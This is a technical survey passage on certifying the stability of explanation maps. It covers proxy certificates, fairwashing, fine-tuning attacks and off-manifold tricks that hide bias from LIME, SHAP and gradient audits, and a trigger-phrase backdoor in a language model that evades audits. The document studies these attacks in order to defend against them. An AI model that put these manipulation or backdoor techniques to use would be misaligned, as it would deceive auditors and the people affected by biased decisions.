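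In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) use a proxy certificate that allows for altered images. The proxy approves an input if the network is confident enough in the label on a single noisy copy. To set the confidence threshold, they run the compute-intensive certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and limit how often the proxy approves images that the certificate rejects. A smoothing bound then extends this limit to perturbed inputs. On average over future inputs, the chance that a perturbation changes the prediction and the proxy still approves the input is at most 5%.

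On ImageNet, with ResNet-50, $\sigma=0.5$ and a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of images with 2,000 passes per image. The proxy accepted 56.1% with 51 passes, 50 of which only determined the label. Running ordinary smoothing on the images the proxy did not accept raised the share to 72.4% but reduced the computational saving to a factor of 2.4. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy alone accepted 29.0% of images, while ordinary smoothing certified 54.7%.

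The 5% limit on false approvals is a share of all inputs, not just approved ones. If the proxy approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of its approvals could be wrong, and at a radius of 0.5, up to 17% could be. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured much lower rates of false approval, 2.3% and 0.3% of all inputs. The rate can be higher for particular classes, so the method is a poor fit for someone who needs assurance about one medical scan.

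This paper's argument could probably carry over to attribution maps. It needs a valid yes-or-no certificate and a score that takes little compute, and "at least 80% of the top features stay" is a yes-or-no statement. But the proxy would save only the copies needed for the proof, and the user would still have to compute the smoothed map. For pixel certificates, a proxy would also have to make tens of thousands of decisions per image. Neither this paper nor *RRISE* tests maps.

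Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound avoid sampling. Zargarbashi and colleagues list one, LipNeXt-2B, with a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, compared with 56.1% for smoothing and 48.5% for their proxy. Such a network would also provide the Lipschitz constant that Lin and colleagues' theorem requires. If a class score has Lipschitz constant 1, the sharper bound derived earlier limits the change in its exact Shapley values under baseline removal to twice the perturbation's length, or 0.28 at this radius. Whether 0.28 is small depends on the size of the scores, and computing the Shapley values still takes many masked inputs.

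## Attacks and failures that the guarantees do not cover

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by gender (1 for a man, −1 for a woman) and income,

$$f=0.9\,x_{\text{gender}}+0.1\,x_{\text{income}},$$

and approves anyone with a positive score. The gradient map is $(0.9,\,0.1)$, so a regulator who sees it will notice that gender dominates. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, show how the bank could hide this. It adds a redundant feature, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income, and adds $1000\,(0.4\,x_{\text{income}}-x_{\text{taxes}})$ to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient is now $(0.9,\,400.1,\,-1000)$, and gender looks negligible.

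The altered model is linear, so its gradient is the same at every input and no perturbation of any size changes the attribution map. Its stability certificate is therefore perfect, as is the original model's. The certificate does not distinguish the two models because the proof covers only changes to the input and assumes the model is fixed.

### How far manipulation can go

The trick works because real applicants lie on a plane in the three-dimensional space of inputs. Their scores determine the gradient along the plane but not perpendicular to it. Anders and colleagues generalise this to data on a $d$-dimensional surface in a $D$-dimensional space. They prove that, for any target map, some model has the same outputs on all the data and a gradient map whose mean squared error from the target is at most $d/D$, once both maps are scaled so that no entry exceeds 0.5. Researchers generally believe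 that $d$ is much smaller than $D$ for photographs.

The bound is weak for a target with few high scores, since even a map of zeros satisfies it if the target highlights at most $4d$ features. The attack can match the target more closely than the bound guarantees, because the manipulator can make the gradient across the surface as large as necessary, as with the factor of 1,000 above.

As a defence, Anders and colleagues keep only the part of the gradient that runs along the data surface. For both loan models this gives about $(0.90,\,0.09,\,0.03)$, so gender ranks first again. With real data, the surface has to be estimated first.

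Large image classifiers can be manipulated in the same way. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned three ImageNet networks so that their maps highlighted the picture's frame or moved away from the pixels they had highlighted before. Accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points. The manipulation succeeded on more than half of 10,000 validation images in 17 of 18 combinations of network, goal and targeted attribution method. Heo, Joo and Moon also swapped the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in pictures that contained both. The swap worked on about 95% of these pictures on VGG19 with LRP, but almost never on DenseNet-121.

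Heo and colleagues removed pixels in order of importance to test whether a network's reasoning had changed along with its map. Removing the pixels ranked highest by the original map affected the manipulated network almost exactly as it had affected the network before manipulation. Removing those ranked highest by the new map had less effect than removing random pixels. A deletion test could therefore expose this manipulation even when a stability certificate cannot.

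Training a network to keep its predicted labels under attack did not prevent the manipulation, and it had not protected attribution maps from input attacks in the earlier MNIST test either. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate, and its maps looked convincingly wrong only after VGG19 had lost about 10 percentage points of top-5 accuracy. However, Heo and colleagues had optimised against the plain gradient, so an attack aimed at SmoothGrad itself might reduce accuracy less.

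LIME and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's way of estimating Shapley values) work by removing features. This gives them a different weakness, because they query the model on artificial inputs that often look unlike real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that used only race or gender on real cases but behaved innocuously on inputs that looked artificial. The data described 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants.

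| Data | Sensitive feature displaced from first place, LIME | The same, SHAP | Agreement with the openly biased classifier, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The classifiers built to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions as the openly biased ones, but those built to fool SHAP made different decisions on up to a quarter of real cases. Researchers are still looking for defences, and *SHLIME* (2025) is a recent attempt.

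### Poisoned data, backdoors and false reports

Anani and colleagues list backdoors and data poisoning alongside model manipulation as ways to attack explanations. An attacker who can add training examples can teach the model a backdoor, a rare trigger that changes the prediction whenever it appears, without access to the model's weights. Any certificate computed afterwards applies to the poisoned model.

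Adding a trigger usually changes an image by much more than the certificates cover. A white patch of 10 × 10 pixels on a black background changes 300 colour values by 1 each, an $\ell_2$ change of about 17. The largest smoothing radius on ImageNet is 0.22.

Attribution maps of clean inputs may not reveal a backdoor. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to predict which Telegram messages people would forward widely. They planted a trigger phrase in 20% of one class's training messages. Adding the phrase to messages of the other class then produced the attacker's label in 99% of cases, compared with 39% without poisoning. Tests of the predictions on clean messages, which did not contain the phrase, failed to detect the backdoor, as did an audit of the attribution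 maps for those messages.

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and give a false explanation of it. *Fairwashing* (2019) presents an algorithm that searches for simple rules that look fair but agree closely with an unfair model. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) measures this agreement as fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the model give the same answer. Suppose a model rejects 50 out of 1,000 applicants because of their gender. Rules that differ from the model only in those 50 cases have 95% fidelity but show none of the discrimination.

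An attribution map makes no predictions, so an auditor cannot check its fidelity by comparing predictions with the model's. A provider could send every applicant the same harmless map, which would pass any stability test because it never changes. To rule this out, the auditor has to compute the map from the model that makes the decisions.

### A bound for changes to the model

The second theorem of Lin and colleagues does cover changes to the model, for attribution methods that remove features. Let $f$ be the original model, $f'$ the changed model, and $\Delta$ the largest difference between their outputs on any input.

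For each set $S$ of visible features, the values inserted for the hidden ones do not depend on the model. The outputs $f_S$ and $f'_S$ are therefore averages over the same completed inputs, and they differ by at most $\Delta$. With the same weights as in the first theorem, each score changes by at most $2\Delta$, or $\Delta$ for RISE. With $d$ scores,

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\|_2\;\le\;\begin{cases}2\sqrt d\,\Delta&\text{Shapley, Banzhaf, leave-one-out}\\ \sqrt d\,\Delta&\text{RISE.}\end{cases}$$

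For exact Shapley values, the factor $\sqrt d$ is again unnecessary. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as for input changes, the sets of size $s$ contribute at most

$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{d}{s\,(d-1)(d-s)}}.$$

Summing these over all $s$ from 1 to $d-1$ and including the empty and full sets gives a total below $\pi\Delta$ for any number of features. The published bound is $28\Delta$ for 196 patches.

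Plain gradients have no such bound. Adding the ripple $\eta\sin(x_1/\eta^2)$ to a model changes its output by at most $\eta$ but its gradient by up to $1/\eta$, so two nearly identical models can have completely different gradient maps. With Gaussian smoothing of standard deviation $\sigma$, if the outputs of two models $f$ and $f'$ differ by at most $\Delta$, their SmoothGrad maps differ by at most $0.80\,\Delta/\sigma$, which is 0.032 for $\Delta=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.25$. This holds because the difference between the maps in any direction is the average of $(f-f')\,t/\sigma$, where $t$ is the noise in that direction in standard deviations, and the average of $|t|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$.

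### Why agreement on real data is not enough

The original and altered loan models give each real applicant the same score, but $\Delta$ has no upper limit. For an applicant with an income of 1, setting taxes to zero adds 400 to the altered model's score and doesn't change the original's.

Lin and colleagues describe the problem with a more general inequality. Suppose both models' outputs lie between $-B$ and $B$, and they differ by at most $\Delta_{\text{real}}$ on realistic inputs. If $Q$ is the probability that a completed input is realistic, then

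$$|f_S-f'_S|\;\le\;Q\,\Delta_{\text{real}}+2B\,(1-Q).$$

When nearly all completed inputs are unrealistic, $Q$ is close to zero and the bound is close to $2B$, which holds for any two models. Slack and colleagues exploited this gap.

Conditional removal closes this gap because it makes every completed input realistic, so $Q=1$ and only differences on realistic inputs count. The table shows the maps for a man with an income of 1, on a scale where the average income is 0. In this example, there are equal numbers of men and women, and income is unrelated to gender.

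| Map | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, baseline of zero, original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Shapley, baseline of zero, altered model | 0.9 | 400.1 | −400 |
| Shapley, conditional removal, both models | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Lin and colleagues compared two logistic models with weights $(5,0,3,1)$ and $(0,5,3,1)$ on data where the first two features were always equal, so the models made the same predictions. The models' Shapley maps were nearly identical under conditional removal but could differ greatly under baseline and marginal removal. When the first two features were less correlated, the models' predictions on the data differed, and the advantage of conditional removal shrank.

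Conditional removal can make attributions harder to interpret. In the table, taxes get half of income's credit even in the original model, which ignores them. The method also requires an estimate of which values occur together, and errors in that estimate produce unrealistic inputs again. An auditor should not rely on the provider for this estimate.

### What an auditor would need

The theorem bounds the distance from a reference map, so an auditor needs a reference model that is already trustworthy. The bound can be useful when a company compresses a model it has examined thoroughly, and Lin and colleagues mention compression as an application. It doesn't help with a model from an unknown source. The intervals over network weights described earlier have the same limitation, since they cover only models close to a given one.

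The auditor also needs an upper bound on $\Delta$ for every input the attribution method might construct, which agreement on a test set does not provide. Someone with access to both models could compute and compare both maps for the inputs of interest. The theorem is more useful for a guarantee about all inputs, which requires a proof that the outputs stay close.

Finally, the model that was tested has to be the one in use. For closed models, Shakhovska and colleagues suggest audits at the vendor or by a third party, and secure hardware that can confirm which model is running.

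### Lighting, rotations and other large changes

Raising every colour value of an ImageNet photograph by one grey level brightens it almost invisibly, but the change has an $\ell_2$ length of $388/255\approx1.5$, about seven times the largest smoothing radius. The gradient intervals cover such a change, but only for small networks and images. Neither guarantee covers turning a single pixel from black to white, which has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.7.

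Rotating a 224 × 224 image by one degree moves its corners by almost three pixels. If this changes the colour values by a root mean square of 10 grey levels, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 15, with pixel values scaled to [0, 1]. The usual measures of change are also unsuitable. When an object moves, a correct map should move with it, so top-k overlap can fall even though nothing is wrong. A certificate for rotations would have to rotate the second map back before comparing it with the first, but it would need to cover only a range of angles instead of every direction in a 150,528-dimensional space.

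### Stable maps that barely depend on the model

Lin and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained wine-quality network with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. Maps from removal methods gradually lost all correlation with the originals. Maps from integrated gradients and Input × Gradient still had a correlation of about 0.5 with the originals when the whole network was random. On MNIST, the correlations for these two methods fell only slightly.

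Both methods multiply a gradient by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so part of the map is a copy of the input. That part is stable under small perturbations whatever the network has learned. A certificate is therefore poor evidence that the map describes the model, as with the constant last-layer maps described earlier.

### Certifying predictions is not a substitute

Shakhovska and colleagues prove that even thorough testing of a model's predictions does not make certificates for explanations unnecessary. They compare a model with an altered copy that differs only in its weight on one feature. Because that feature is zero throughout the test data, both models give identical outputs there. Their accuracy, calibration and all other statistics based on those outputs are therefore the same, but their gradient maps differ. In a numerical example, both models were 82% accurate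 on the test data, but the altered copy's accuracy fell to 41% when the feature became active after deployment.

In this construction, as in the loan example, a manipulator can change a model's maps without changing its predictions on test data. The alteration in the loan example hides the bias, but here the gradient map reveals the alteration. Maps contain information that those predictions lack, and Shakhovska and colleagues detect the altered model by comparing its map with a trusted reference.

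They also claim that certified robustness of predictions cannot separate the two models, and that an auditor must have access to gradients, weights or activations. Both claims are too strong, because a robustness certificate uses inputs outside the test data, where the extra feature is no longer zero. For a linear classifier, the exact radius within which the label stays the same is the absolute score divided by the length of the weight vector. The weight vector that generated their data has length 3.05, and the extra weight of 8 raises this to 8.56, so every radius shrinks by a factor of 2.8. For the loan models, the factor is about 1,200. An auditor who can query the models on chosen inputs could detect both alterations, although a nonlinear model might confine the change to inputs that the auditor does not try.

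Their poisoning experiment gives weaker support than they suggest. They planted a rare cue in up to 80% of the training messages of one class. The attacker's success rate rose from 28% to 88%, and accuracy on similarly poisoned validation messages rose from 73% to 89%. The drift of the model's average attribution profile from a clean reference, measured as one minus cosine similarity, rose from 0.10 to 0.18. They call this drift the only measured quantity that tracks the attack, but in their published figures accuracy correlates with the attacker's success as closely as drift does (0.80 for accuracy, 0.79 for drift). Their certificate also permits a drift of up to 0.20, so the poisoned model would pass. A clean model trained on only 2,400 messages has the same drift, 0.18.

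### Conformal certificates

For the stability of maps under input changes, Shakhovska and colleagues propose a conformal certificate, which uses measurements on past inputs to make a guarantee about the next one. For each of $n$ calibration inputs, the certifier compares the map with those of randomly sampled neighbours and records a high value of the ratio between the change in the map and the change in the input. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these $n$ records, with

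$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ inputs is equally likely, its record is equally likely to have any rank. The record is therefore at or below the threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With 99 calibration inputs and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest record.

A conformal bound needs no Lipschitz constant, but it is not a worst-case guarantee. At 90% coverage, one input in ten may exceed the threshold, and the certificate does not identify which. The bound also assumes that new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data, which fails if an attacker chooses or alters the input, or if the population changes after deployment. A smoothing certificate holds for the specific input, even if an attacker chose it.

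Random neighbours can also miss a dangerous direction. In the two-ReLU network from earlier, 1.6% of the ball of radius 0.11 lies beyond the kink, where the ranking of the features reverses. Twenty random neighbours would all fall outside this region 72% of the time, while an attacker who computes the distance to the kink would find the region immediately.

The paper's main experiments do not test this certificate. They measure drift between the average maps of different models, not between the maps of neighbouring inputs, and their drift limit of 0.20 is fixed rather than computed from calibration data.
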